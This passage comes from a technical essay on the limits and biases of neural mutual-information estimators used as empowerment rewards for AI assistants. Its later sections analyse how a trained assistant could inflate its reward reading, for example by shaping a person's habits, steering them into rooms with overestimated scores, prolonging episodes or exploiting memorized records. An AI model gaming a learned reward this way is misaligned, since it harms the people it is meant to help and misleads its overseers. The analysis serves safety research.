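where I is the true mutual information in nats.

The proof starts from the fact that r averages 1 over all possible shuffled pairs, so the variance of a single r is the average of r² minus 1. Weighting the shuffled pairs by r turns their distribution into that of the true pairs, so the average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true pairs. The average of log r over true pairs is I, by definition. Since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, r averages at least e^I over true pairs.

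The theorem assumes independent samples, an ideal critic and a ratio with finite variance. Under these assumptions, the same limit applies to the NWJ estimate at every n and to the MINE estimate as n becomes large. The batch has to grow in proportion to e^I to keep the noise steady. A less accurate critic can have lower variance, but it gives a looser bound.

In the example with M action sequences, the inequality holds with equality, so the variance is (M − 1)/n. With n = 64 and six possible actions, NWJ's standard deviation is 0.28 nats, or 0.4 bits, which averaging over batches can easily reduce. With 1,024 sequences, it is 4 nats, or 5.8 bits. In 94 percent of batches, no shuffled pair matches, and NWJ gives 11.4 bits when the true value is 10. Most of the other batches have one match, and NWJ gives −11.6 bits. The long-run average is exactly 10 bits, so an estimator can be a lower bound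 on average and still be too high in almost every batch.

MINE takes the logarithm of the average over shuffled pairs. With the ideal critic and no matches, that average is 0 and the estimate is infinite. A real network gives finite scores, so its estimate would be finite but could be much too high. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's estimate from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

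Song and Ermon's remedy is an estimator called SMILE, which replaces very large or very small ratios with fixed limits before averaging them over shuffled pairs. This reduces the variance, but capping the largest ratios also shrinks the amount the formula subtracts, which can make the estimate too high.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that does not depend on the choice of formula. They considered any procedure that takes N independent samples and returns a number, with the guarantee that the number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. The guarantee has to be distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every possible distribution of the data. They showed that if N is at least 50, then with probability at least 0.96 such a procedure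 returns no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

For a million samples this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits.

A sample reveals little about how many rare values a variable has, which limits any guaranteed lower bound on mutual information. For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a lower bound on information is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose a variable has so many rare values that hardly any of them appear twice in N samples. Now replace those values with a much shorter list whose length is a fixed multiple of N². Repeats are still unlikely, by the same arithmetic as in the birthday problem, so the samples look the same as before. But the entropy is now at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A procedure that guarantees a lower bound cannot return more than that for the short list, and since the samples look the same in both cases, it will usually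 return an equally low number for the original variable.

McAllester and Stratos also proved a limit of ln N for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Mutual information is the divergence between the distributions of true pairs and shuffled pairs. In their version, the procedure knows one distribution completely and has samples only from the other. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version for procedures that have only samples from both, and concludes that a high-confidence lower bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

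The theorem depends heavily on the guarantee being distribution-free. Suppose designers program an agent to toss a fair coin for each of 100 moves, and the outcome reveals every toss. The designers know that the entropy of the actions is 100 bits, so to use Barber and Agakov's bound they only need to measure the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the right sequence. They can mix 1 percent of uniform guessing into the decoder, so that no sample scores below about −107 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then guarantees more than 94 bits with 99 percent confidence from 1,000 samples, compared with the distribution-free limit of 27 bits for the same number of samples.

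An assistant's designers cannot use this method directly, because they do not know the distribution of the person's choices. But they may not need it, since even at 50 samples the limit is 18.5 bits, many times more than one action among six can carry. The theorem matters for long sequences of actions and for information about detailed states.

The theorem also limits only what a procedure can guarantee. An estimator with no guarantee can return a larger number, which may be correct. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately, each with an upper bound, and subtracts one from the other. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. They also found an error in a published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The proof applied Hoeffding's inequality as if MINE averaged the critic's scores, but MINE averages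 their exponentials, which have a far larger range.

### What newer estimators assume

Recent estimators get past some of these limits by giving up a guarantee or by assuming something about the data.

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, gave up the guarantee. Their method, InfoNCE-anchor, adds training examples in which none of the candidates is the true partner, along with a "none of these" option that has a fixed score. Because that score is fixed, the critic can no longer freely raise all its scores for a given situation. The ideal critic's score is therefore log r, and its average over true pairs is the mutual information. With K = 64, that average would be exactly 7 bits for 128 sequences and 10 bits for 1,024. But this result assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the ratio exactly.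 Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. In their tests, with batches of 64 and true values from 2 to 10 bits, it followed the true value more closely than earlier estimators did.

Foresti and colleagues analysed MINDE, an estimator that uses diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data. MINDE measures how much the denoising of one variable changes when the network is also given the other variable. For one version of MINDE, the number of samples required grows linearly with the dimension of one of the variables and less than linearly with the information, I. This result assumes that the function the network learns never becomes too steep, but for two variables with a joint bell-shaped distribution, the steepness grows roughly as e^(2I). The assumption is therefore reasonable if the information is spread over many coarse controls, such as dials with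 a few settings each, but not if it all passes through one very fine dial.

Very high mutual information between two variables is hard to estimate accurately, even with unlimited data. In the bell-shaped (Gaussian) case, the mutual information depends only on their correlation. Foresti and colleagues calculate that once the information reaches about 6.6 nats (9.5 bits), the correlation is within a millionth of 1. An error of a millionth in the correlation, which is close to the limit of ordinary low-precision arithmetic, then substantially changes the estimate.

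The number of measurements is a separate difficulty from the amount of information. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that a neural estimator can work with few samples if a small number of hidden variables explain all the dependence. With 10 hidden variables behind 500 measurements on each side, 256 samples were enough to estimate a true value of 4 bits. The ceiling still applied, and InfoNCE with batches of 128 levelled off near 7 bits when the true value was 8. With the same 4 bits spread over 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimates stayed far too low even with about 100,000 samples.

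An assistant can affect whether this assumption holds, because its actions help determine how the person's choices influence the world. Suppose one arrangement gives the person 4 bits of influence through a few strong effects, and another gives them 5 bits through hundreds of weak ones. An estimator with this limitation could easily score the first arrangement higher, and training would then steer the assistant toward it.

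## How a policy could push the reading above the true value

If an assistant's reward is a valid lower bound, the readings cannot exceed the true value on average. Suppose a program collects fresh records after every change to the assistant and applies the InfoNCE formula to them. If the average reading rises to 3 bits, the records contain at least 3 bits of mutual information. The critic's mistakes can only lower the average, so a policy that moved toward those mistakes would lose reward.

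This is the strongest reply to the worry that training will inflate the reading, and it is correct when its conditions hold. But each of the main methods for training assistants breaks at least one of those conditions.

### What the guarantee needs

Poole and colleagues prove the guarantee using a standard inequality, log z ≤ z − 1. Let r be how much more likely a pair is in the true data than in the shuffled data, and let r̂ be any estimate of r. Setting z = r̂/r and averaging over the true pairs gives, in nats,

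average of log r̂ over true pairs ≤ true information + (average of r̂ over shuffled pairs − 1)

The left side is the reading, so the reading can be too high only if r̂ averages more than 1 over shuffled pairs. InfoNCE prevents this by dividing each candidate's exponentiated score by the mean over all K candidates. If none of the candidates is the true partner, they are interchangeable, and these ratios average exactly 1. The term in brackets is then 0 for any critic.

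The guarantee also requires records from the current policy and a critic that has not trained on them. For Barber and Agakov's bound, the entropy of the person's actions must also be correct.

Even when all of this holds, the reading can rise without any gain in control. Suppose a house gives the person 2 bits of influence, but it is so cluttered that the critic's reading is only 1.2. An assistant that tidies up might raise the reading to 1.9 while the person's influence stays at 2 bits. The reading is still below the true value, but the assistant has earned 0.7 bits of reward only because the person's influence became easier to estimate. Tidying would also earn more than an action that raised the person's influence to 2.5 bits but the reading only to 1.5.

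### Raw scores

Each InfoNCE term divides exp f for the true pair by the mean of exp f over all K candidates. Adding c(x) to every score for a situation x multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp c(x), which cancels. The loss is therefore the same for every choice of c, so minimizing it does not force c to be 0.

For many purposes this freedom is an advantage. In *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, Ma and Collins (2018) proved that this kind of ranking task gives consistent estimates under weaker assumptions than classifying each pair as real or fake. But a reward that compares different situations needs scores on a common scale, which ranking does not guarantee because it uses only the differences between scores for the same situation.

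ESR's reward is the score that includes the person's action minus the score that leaves it out. If one-sided InfoNCE had trained both scores, they would have leftover terms c₁ and c₂, and in any given state

average reward = true information + average of (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose room A gives the person 2 bits of influence and has no leftover error, while room B gives 1 bit and has a leftover error of +1.5 bits. The readings are then 2 bits for room A and 2.5 for room B. Room B's reading is too high and puts it above room A, so the assistant leads the person into room B, where they have half as much influence.

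Retraining on more records from room B would not remove the leftover, because a critic fits those records equally well with or without it. The leftover is possible even though the scores are inner products. If one entry of the encoding ψ is the same for every later state, the matching entry of φ can shift all the scores for a situation by any amount.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in agents that choose the action with the highest score for reaching a goal. With InfoNCE, that action may not be the one most likely to reach the goal, so the paper adds a penalty to reduce how much the leftover depends on the action. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) notes that sampling can be used to estimate the leftover. When a situation has no leftover, the exponentiated scores for randomly drawn later states average 1. If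 the whole error in room B came from c₁, the average there would be 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

### When the leftover is a constant

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats ESR's leftover terms as constants. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) derives that the corresponding terms are constant for the ideal critic of a symmetrized loss like ESR's. An extra term that depended on the situation would disrupt the half of the loss that chooses between situations, and one that depended on the future would disrupt the half that chooses between futures.

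That reasoning has an exception when parts of the world share no later states. Suppose a house has two wings, and nobody in one wing ever reaches the other. If every score that pairs a situation in the east wing with a later state in the east wing rose by 1.5 bits, the increase would cancel in both halves of the loss, because scores between the wings are already so low that they contribute almost nothing to any denominator. An assistant that decides which wing a person enters could then favour the east wing only because of the extra 1.5 bits.

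Records from before the decision would remove this error, because a situation that can lead to either wing puts both wings' scores on the same scale. So retraining ESR's encoders corrects a leftover that varies between states, as long as the stored records connect those states.

Even a truly constant error in the reward can change which policy is best if the assistant can affect how long the episode lasts. Myers and colleagues write that the constant does not affect which policy is best, which is right if every episode has the same length. Suppose instead that the episode ends when the person reaches their destination, and the reward is 0.5 bits too high at every step. Each step of delay then adds 0.5 bits to the assistant's total reward, before discounting, even if the person has no influence at all. If the reward were 0.5 bits too low, the assistant would gain by ending the episode early.

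### Does a larger batch remove the leftover?

EELMA, the estimator that Song and colleagues built for language-model agents, also subtracts one raw score from another. But the loss in its published algorithm includes only the half that trains the estimator to pick the right future for a situation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the leftover terms can therefore depend on the situation and the action, and may not cancel. The reading approximates effective empowerment only if the difference between those two terms averages close to zero.

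They add that both terms vanish at the global optimum as K, the number of candidates, goes to infinity. The algebra above contradicts this, because the factor exp c(x) cancels exactly for every K. A critic with a large leftover can therefore still be a global optimum, however large K is.

The normalized score converges as K grows, because the mean over the candidates approaches its long-run average and dividing by that mean removes c(x). *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a proof along these lines, starting from a critic with an arbitrary leftover and canceling the leftover by normalizing before letting the number of candidates go to infinity. EELMA's readings come from raw scores, which are not normalized.

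The leftovers may well be small in practice, since EELMA's readings closely followed the true values in the small worlds where Song and colleagues could compute them. But when a web-browsing agent typed invalid passwords, the readings averaged −0.15 bits, although the true quantity cannot be negative. Song and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited samples or approximation error. A leftover that varied between actions could also produce them.

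Normalizing the two scores before subtracting would remove the leftovers, but the difference would still not be a lower bound on the true value. Suppose the situation alone carries 4 bits about the future and the person's action adds nothing. If the network without the action recovers 3.2 bits and the network with it recovers 3.8, both are valid lower bounds. But their difference is 0.6 bits, while the true value is 0. The assistant would gain by moving to places where the network without the action does worse. Further training on those places would shrink this error.

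### Assuming that the person's choices are varied

A designer who uses Barber and Agakov's bound without knowing the entropy of the person's actions might assume that all actions are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits for four doors.

Suppose all four doors are shut. Out of habit, the person tries one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time. The outcome reveals nothing about which door they tried, so the best a decoder can do is to learn these frequencies. Its average log-probability is

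0.97 × log₂ 0.97 + 0.03 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ −0.24 bits

The reading is therefore 2 − 0.24, or about 1.76 bits, and the true value is 0. In general, with an ideal decoder,

reading = true information + (assumed entropy − actual entropy)

The error grows as the person becomes more predictable. If they always tried the same door, the reading would be 2 bits, the same as for someone who chooses freely among four open doors. An assistant could earn most of this reward by recommending the same door every time, or by making the others inconvenient to try. Once the person had formed this habit, opening all four doors would add only 0.24 bits.

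Poole and colleagues note that when the entropy is unknown, one can still use the decoder term to compare how informative different variables are about the same action. This works because the entropy is the same for each variable. But an assistant can change the person's habits, which makes the entropy differ between the situations that the reward compares.

Retraining the decoder doesn't remove the error, because the decoder in the example is already perfect. If the program simulates the person and draws their actions evenly, the assumed entropy is correct, and the reading measures what the person could do instead of what they usually do.

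Another option is to train a second network to predict the person's actions from the situation, and to use its average log loss as the entropy. But that loss is never below the true entropy on average, so any error in the predictor raises the reading. A predictor that still assigns equal probability to each action after the person has formed a habit would give the same 1.76 bits. Retraining the predictor helps, but the retraining has to keep up with habits that the assistant may be changing.

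### Noise that looks like control

A variance bonus can send a copilot toward gusty air, because the bonus counts the wind's effects as well as the player's. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues raised a more worrying case, asking what a wheelchair would do if it tried to empower its occupant with this bonus. A pedestrian crossing almost always takes people to the other side of the road, while jaywalking has many possible outcomes, so on the formula alone the wheelchair would get a larger bonus for jaywalking.

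Unlike information, variance also depends on distance. A choice that moves the lander 1 unit to the left or right gives a variance of 1. If it moves the lander 10 units instead, the variance is 100, but the choice still carries 1 bit. A copilot could therefore raise the bonus by making the lander move farther in response to each command.

Du and colleagues checked the bonus against better measures. On a simulated pendulum, it peaked at the upright position, as true empowerment does. In a gridworld, replacing the empowerment estimate with the variance reduced the assistant's success rate from 100 to 99 percent when the person started in a corner. These checks support using the bonus where outcomes depend mostly on actions, but they provide little evidence about the wheelchair. Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the bonus's properties for later work.

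This measure has no critic to retrain, and more simulations would not help. The tallies of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, do separate control from noise, but only with enough simulated runs. Suppose a person has two possible actions, and a coin toss decides the outcome whichever one they take. With one simulated run per action, the two outcomes differ half the time. When they differ, the formula gives 1 bit, so the average reading is 0.5 bits when the true value is 0. With two runs per action, the average is still 0.28 bits. The reading is 0 in a room where nothing ever changes, so an assistant that relied on a handful of runs would prefer the coin toss.

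### Choosing the highest of many noisy readings

An estimator that is right on average can still give too high a reading for the state the assistant chooses. Suppose a thousand states are equally empowering, and the critic's errors in them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. If the assistant chooses the state with the highest reading, the error there is probably large and positive. For normally distributed errors, the formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) puts the expected maximum of a thousand draws at 3.24 standard deviations, so the reading for the chosen state is about 0.65 bits too high on average.

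In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. When three options have equal true values, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a bug in the original simulation that had made the disappointment seem to shrink too quickly. The correction raised the expected disappointment for options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

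If the states are equally empowering, the person loses nothing whichever one the assistant picks. But suppose the thousand states each have 1 bit of empowerment and one more has 1.5. With the same errors, the assistant passes over the best state about three times in four, because at least one of the thousand usually has a higher reading. Lower bounds have the same problem, because a critic that underestimates empowerment on average can underestimate it more in some states than in others, and the policy will favour the states with the smaller underestimates.

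Whether a policy can inflate the reading by returning to an overestimated state depends on whether the error changes between visits. If the error comes from sampling noise and each visit draws a new batch, the errors average out and returning does not raise the average reading. An error in a network's weights stays the same until the next update, so the policy can get the same inflated reading on every visit until then.

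Retraining corrects the error in the states the assistant visits, but the assistant can then move to the state with the next highest reading. In the example with a thousand equal states, the second highest reading is still about 0.6 bits too high, the tenth about 0.47 and the hundredth about 0.26. If each round of retraining corrected only one state, the overestimate would fall slowly. Real networks generalize between states, so correcting one state may also correct neighbouring states or introduce new errors in them.

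Researchers make a similar selection when they train several assistants and report the one with the highest reading. If five assistants are equally good and their readings each have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the highest reading is about 0.23 bits too high on average. A critic trained from scratch on new records would not share the error that made the winner look good.

### Critics trained on reused or outdated records

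The lower-bound guarantee fails if the critic has memorized the records it scores. Suppose all four doors are shut, and the stored data contain one record of each door being tried. The state also includes the view from a window, which happened to show sun after the first door, rain after the second, snow after the third and fog after the fourth. A large enough network can learn which weather followed each door. If the program then scores the same four records, the network given the action assigns the right weather a probability of 1 and the network without it assigns 1/4, so the reading is 2 bits even though the true value is 0.

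On a record the encoders hadn't trained on, the memorized link would usually be wrong, and the average reading would fall below zero. But the published summary of ESR's algorithm has no step that sets records aside for computing the reward. The algorithm uses a replay buffer of past episodes, so the encoders may already have trained on the records they score.

This kind of overfitting is worst where stored records are few and states contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so the reward could lead an assistant toward unfamiliar, visually busy places. Retraining would usually correct it, because as records from such a place accumulate, they come to include the person trying each door in every kind of weather, and the apparent link between the two disappears.

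Outdated records cause a different error. Suppose an assistant used to leave the four doors open and now shuts them as the person approaches. The starting situation and the assistant's first action look the same in both cases. If 90 percent of the stored episodes are old and the person chooses each door equally often, ideal encoders trained on the mixture give an average estimate of 1.8 bits over the stored records. The person's actual influence under the current policy is 0 bits.

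The same encoders give the right answer if the program scores only new episodes. The person now always ends up in the hall, which is equally likely whichever door they tried, so the reading is 0. More generally, if the encoders fit the old data perfectly and the person's habits haven't changed, the average reading on new episodes cannot exceed the true value, because Kullback–Leibler divergence is convex. Inflated readings come mainly from scoring old outcomes as if they were new.

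The exception is when the person's habits have changed. Suppose the doors are still open, but the person now always goes to the library. Effective empowerment has fallen to 0, but encoders trained when the person chose evenly among the doors would still give 2 bits, even on new records. If the assistant caused the change by steering the person toward the library, the reading would stay too high until the encoders had adapted to the new behavior.

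Errors from a mismatch between the data and the policy can also add up over time. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* proves that its agents improve, up to a possible loss of 2γε/(1 − γ), even though their critics learn from data collected in pursuit of other goals. The discount factor is γ, and ε is an upper bound on how much the mismatch changes the value of any action. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 198 times ε. The theorem concerns reaching goals, not empowerment, but ESR also sums its reward over many steps, so small errors in the same direction would add up there too.

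Retraining on recent records removes this kind of error once the assistant and the person have settled down.

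## Tests of estimators where the true information is known

Researchers measure an estimator's error by generating data whose mutual information they can calculate and comparing its estimate with the true value. The standard test uses correlated Gaussian data. Each record is a pair (x, y), where x and y are lists of 20 normally distributed numbers and each number in x has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in y. The true information is −10 ln(1 − ρ²) nats, so researchers can set it to any value by adjusting ρ.

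Poole and colleagues raised ρ in steps while the critic was training. With batches of 64, InfoNCE gave steady readings that levelled off at its ceiling, while NWJ came closer to the true value but swung widely. Song and Ermon ran a similar test and published the size of each estimator's average error, though not its direction:

| Estimator | Average error at 2, 6 and 10 nats | Variance at 2, 6 and 10 nats |
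|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.25, 2.31, 5.89 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.00 |
| NWJ | 0.12, 0.75, 2.97 | 0.06, 1.36, 99.0 |
| SMILE (tightest cap) | 0.15, 0.32, 0.03 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.34 |
| Flow model | 0.11, 0.15, 0.17 | 0.05, 0.13, 0.19 |

A flow model learns the distributions of x, of y and of the (x, y) pairs separately, and the information is calculated from those. With a batch of 64, InfoNCE cannot give an estimate above 4.16 nats, so its estimate is certainly too low when the true information is 10 nats. NWJ's variance of 99 means its standard deviation is about 10 nats, as large as the true information.

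The last two rows look much better, but Song and Ermon also tested the estimators after cubing every number in y, which loses no information. At 10 nats, cubing raised SMILE's error from 0.03 to 2.16 and the flow model's from 0.17 to 3.55.

Poole and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of InfoNCE and NWJ in a blended bound, with a setting α that raises the ceiling from log K to log(K/α). On their cubed data, α = 0.01 worked best, which gives a ceiling of 8.8 nats for K = 64. But none of their bounds had both a small error and a small variance when the information was high and the batch was small.

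### Readings that are too low

Tests on Gaussian data make the estimators look more accurate than they are on other data. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) built forty tasks from Gaussian, uniform and Student distributions (a Student distribution resembles a Gaussian but produces extreme values more often). In many tasks they stretched or twisted the data reversibly, which left the true information unchanged. One twist rotates each point around the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, turning a cloud of points into a spiral. With 10,000 records, the neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data but only up to about 2 nats after the spiral twist. On Student data with the most extreme values, their estimates were well below the true values.

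Neural estimators had one advantage that matters for assistants, whose logs contain many variables that the person's actions don't affect. KSG, an older method that compares distances between neighbouring records and uses no network, found about 10 percent of the information when only two pairs of variables carried any, among 25 variables on each side. The neural estimators' accuracy held steady, but they also missed information when ten pairs each carried some.

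Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, made tests out of real images and text. They tossed a fair coin to choose the digit 0 or 1, then picked two different handwritten examples of that digit. The two pictures have nothing in common except which digit they show, so they share 1 bit of information. Combining ten such digits into one picture gives 10 bits. For text, Lee and Rhee did the same with numerical encodings of film reviews.

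When the true information was 10 bits, InfoNCE's typical error was slightly over 4 bits on Gaussian, image and text data, about the error that a batch size of 64 would force. No estimator was best on all three types of data. SMILE with its tightest cap was off by about 0.6 bits on text but 2 bits on images, where NWJ did better.

The formula behind MINE, used without MINE's adjustments to training, had a typical error of thousands of bits on Gaussian data but only 1.5 bits on text. Part of the reason may be that the ratio r, which these formulas average over shuffled pairs, varies much more for Gaussian data. When the true information is 10 bits, the variance of r is about 1,000 if the two records share one of many equally likely labels, but about a million for Gaussian pairs. A person's choice among a few actions is more like a label than a Gaussian, so the worst Gaussian results may not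 apply to assistants.

Irrelevant variation harmed the estimates more than image size did. Enlarging the images from 100 pixels to 10,000 made almost no difference when the true information was 1 bit. But when Lee and Rhee pasted the digits onto unrelated photographs, every estimator's accuracy fell sharply once the background passed 40 percent of full strength. At full strength, only MINE gave an estimate above zero. The true information was 2 bits at every background strength, so removing the background would have raised the estimates without changing the true information.

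One remedy is to compress the data first. Foresti and colleagues found that variational estimators failed completely on raw colour photographs. After a trained network had reduced each photograph to 16 or 512 numbers, the same estimators gave estimates within 0.05 nats of the true values, which ranged from 0 to 2.3 nats.

### Readings that are too high

Clear overestimates are rarer in these tests, and the variational estimators did well when the true information was zero. In the image tests of Foresti and colleagues, MINE and NWJ had an error of 0.00 when the two images were unrelated.

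MINDE, the estimator based on diffusion models, was less reliable. One version was off by 4.06 nats on unrelated compressed photographs and by 6.50 nats when the true value was 2.3. Both errors must be overestimates, because MINDE adds up squared differences and so its estimates cannot be negative. Another version was off by only 0.07 nats on the unrelated photographs. Foresti and colleagues found that estimators of this kind tend to overestimate when they have few samples.

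Song and Ermon looked for errors in another way. They used images whose true information is unknown and checked the estimates against rules that the true values must obey. Unrelated images share no information. Adding a processed copy of something already in the record adds no information. Two independent pairs of images carry twice as much information as one pair.

MINE broke the second rule. In tests with handwritten digits, its estimate rose by 30 percent when a rotated copy was added and by 28 percent when a shifted copy was added. In a house, this would be like getting credit for extra influence by putting up a second screen that repeats the first. Lee and Rhee object that such tests can mislead because they have no true value to compare with. A ratio of 1.3 does leave open which of the two estimates is wrong, but a reward that rises when no information has been added is a problem either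 way.

InfoNCE's estimate did not rise when the copy was added. It also did not rise when Song and Ermon added a second, independent pair of images, which should have doubled it. The estimate had probably already reached its ceiling. If so, it satisfied the second rule only because it could not rise any further.

### Readings in the wrong order

An estimator that gives the same reading when the information doubles has already failed to rank the two cases correctly. Lee and Rhee found a case in which the estimates reversed the order. They passed both pictures of each pair through a trained image-recognition network and estimated how much information the two sets of outputs shared at each layer. Each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so the outputs cannot share more information at later layers than at earlier ones. The estimates nevertheless rose from the early layers to the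 late ones.

An estimator can also give very different estimates for two data sets with equal information. Foresti and colleagues tested MINDE on 64-dimensional data with a true value of 128 nats. When each variable had a bell-shaped distribution, MINDE estimated about 100 nats. When they rescaled the variables to have flat distributions, without changing how x and y depended on each other, it estimated about 50. A policy that could choose how its effects were distributed would be rewarded for making them bell-shaped, and might well do so even if they then carried somewhat less information.

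A larger critic may not make the estimates more accurate. Lee and Rhee varied the critic's depth from one to five layers and found almost no correlation between depth and accuracy on Gaussian, image or text data.

### When the inputs are trained against the reading

Tests of channel capacity require a search for the inputs that carry the most information, whereas the tests described so far don't select data to produce a high reading. *Neural Capacity Estimators* (Mirkarimi, Rini and Farsad, 2021) compared several neural estimators on capacity estimation. *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation* (Mirkarimi, Rini and Farsad, 2022) extended the comparison to more channels.

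They use two networks. One turns random numbers into inputs for the channel, and the other is the critic. Training alternates between them:

1. With the input network held fixed, the critic trains on fresh inputs and outputs.
2. With the critic held fixed, the input network changes its inputs to raise the critic's reading.

This setup resembles the loop between critic and policy in an assistant. It also allows a clear test for overestimates, because any estimate above the capacity is too high, whatever inputs the network has found. An estimate below the capacity is harder to interpret, because the critic may have underestimated the information or the network may not have found the best inputs.

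The first channel adds Gaussian noise to the input, and its capacity has a simple formula. Mirkarimi and colleagues ran ten trials at each of three signal strengths:

| True capacity (nats) | MINE | NWJ | SMILE | DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.474 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 2.307 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.12 | 2.21 |
| 4.605 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.42 | 4.11 |

DINE estimates two entropies and subtracts one from the other. Training the inputs to raise the estimate did not push it far above the true value here. The larger errors are all underestimates, and the two best methods stay within 3 percent of the capacity.

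SMILE overestimated the capacity in other cases. At a signal strength where the capacity is 0.9945 nats, it estimated 1.06 nats when the final measurement used 512 records and 1.001 nats when it used 512,000. On a channel that also limits the input's peak, its estimate exceeded the proven upper bound at two of the five signal strengths. In the worse case, it estimated 1.83 nats against a bound of 1.78.

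MINE produced the largest excess, on a channel whose output is a count of arriving photons. When only the average input was limited, MINE estimated 1.88 nats, against an upper bound of 1.19. That bound is exact only in the limit of strong signals, so part of the gap may be due to error in the bound.

On a version of this channel with background noise, the result also depended heavily on where the search began. MINE gave 1.09 nats when the search started from a few discrete input levels and 0.54 nats when it started from a Gaussian spread of inputs. An established numerical method gave 0.91 nats, so the two estimates were about 20 percent above and 40 percent below that figure.

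The estimators also ranked differently here than they do on fixed data. SMILE was designed for low variance and achieves it on fixed data, but here its estimates varied more from trial to trial than MINE's. InfoNCE had almost no variance in Song and Ermon's tests, but Mirkarimi and colleagues left it out of their results because its variance and bias were so high, and report that in many cases it did not converge to the true capacity. The ceiling doesn't obviously explain this, since with their batches of 256 it would be 5.5 nats, above every capacity in the table. They give no figures for InfoNCE, so it is hard to say what went wrong. Still, a designer who chose an estimator for an assistant by its record on fixed data would have had good reason to choose InfoNCE.

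### How close the tests come to an assistant

The capacity tests train the inputs and keep the channel fixed. An assistant changes the channel, because it affects what follows from the person's actions but doesn't choose those actions.

Poole and colleagues came closer to this in one experiment. They made the correlations between x and y adjustable, so that training could change how strongly y responds to x. They then compared the gradient of each estimate (the direction in which training would push the correlations) with the gradient of the true information. Bounds close to InfoNCE gave the most accurate gradients when the information and the batch were both small, and bounds close to NWJ did when both were large. This is encouraging for InfoNCE, because a single human action carries little information. But the experiment used the ideal critic, which makes no mistakes for a policy to exploit,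 and it measured the gradient only at fixed settings and did not follow it to see where training would end up.

Mirkarimi and colleagues also tested channels in which two senders share one receiver, much as a person and an assistant act on the same world. They subtracted one MINE estimate from another to find the information from one sender when the other's input is known, as ESR subtracts one score from another. They describe their estimates of total capacity as relatively accurate. On an optical channel, the estimated rates fell between the known bounds. The channel again stayed fixed.

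The benchmark data also differ from an assistant's. The benchmark records are independent of one another, while each state in an assistant's log resembles the one before it in the same episode, and some episodes come from older policies. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their tests assume unlimited data and no overfitting. When Foresti and colleagues cut the training data from 10,000 records to 100, InfoNCE's average error rose from about 1.1 nats to about 3, and at 100 records the wider networks did worse than the narrow ones. An assistant that takes a person somewhere new starts with few records of that place.

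In the assistant's favour, one choice among six actions carries at most 1.8 nats of information, and the estimators are most accurate in that range. At 2 nats, their errors on Gaussian data were between 0.1 and 0.25 nats. But these benchmarks test complete estimates, whereas ESR and EELMA use differences between raw scores. Of the two, only EELMA has a published comparison with exact values. The benchmarks also have no bearing on irrelevant control.

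A small average error on fixed data doesn't rule out large errors that a policy could find. Suppose an estimator is exact in 99 kinds of situation and 10 nats too high in one. A benchmark that samples all 100 equally would give an average error of only 0.1 nats. An assistant that is rewarded for high estimates and can reach any of the 100 situations would learn to keep the person in the one where the estimate is wrong.

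## Experiments that trained other systems against information estimates

Researchers have trained many other systems to raise estimates of mutual information, mostly to learn compact descriptions of images or to teach simulated robots a range of movements. In some of these experiments the true mutual information was known, and in others the researchers could check whether the learned descriptions or movements were useful. As in the tests of channel capacity, the system being trained could search for high estimates.

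The learners in most of these experiments have more freedom than an assistant. For example, a robot that learns skills receives a random number and can behave in whatever way makes that number easiest to guess. It therefore controls the signal that the estimator receives, whereas an assistant controls only the channel.

### Estimates that rise while the information stays the same

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, trained two networks on pictures of handwritten digits. One network encoded the top half of each picture and the other the bottom half, and training raised an estimate of the mutual information between the two encodings. Researchers use such methods in the hope that whatever the two halves share, such as which digit they belong to, is worth describing. Tschannen and colleagues then gave the top-half encoding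 to a linear classifier, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, and measured how often it named the right digit. When given raw pixels instead, the classifier was right about 85 percent of the time.

The main experiment used invertible encoders, so the original pixels could be recovered exactly from their output. The two encodings therefore shared exactly as much information as the two halves of the picture, whatever the encoders' settings. Yet the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both rose during training, even on pictures that the networks had not trained on.

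Both formulas give lower bounds, so the estimates could move closer to the true value without the true value rising. The encoders rearranged the information into a form that a very simple critic could use. The assistant that tidied a cluttered house earned its reward in the same way.

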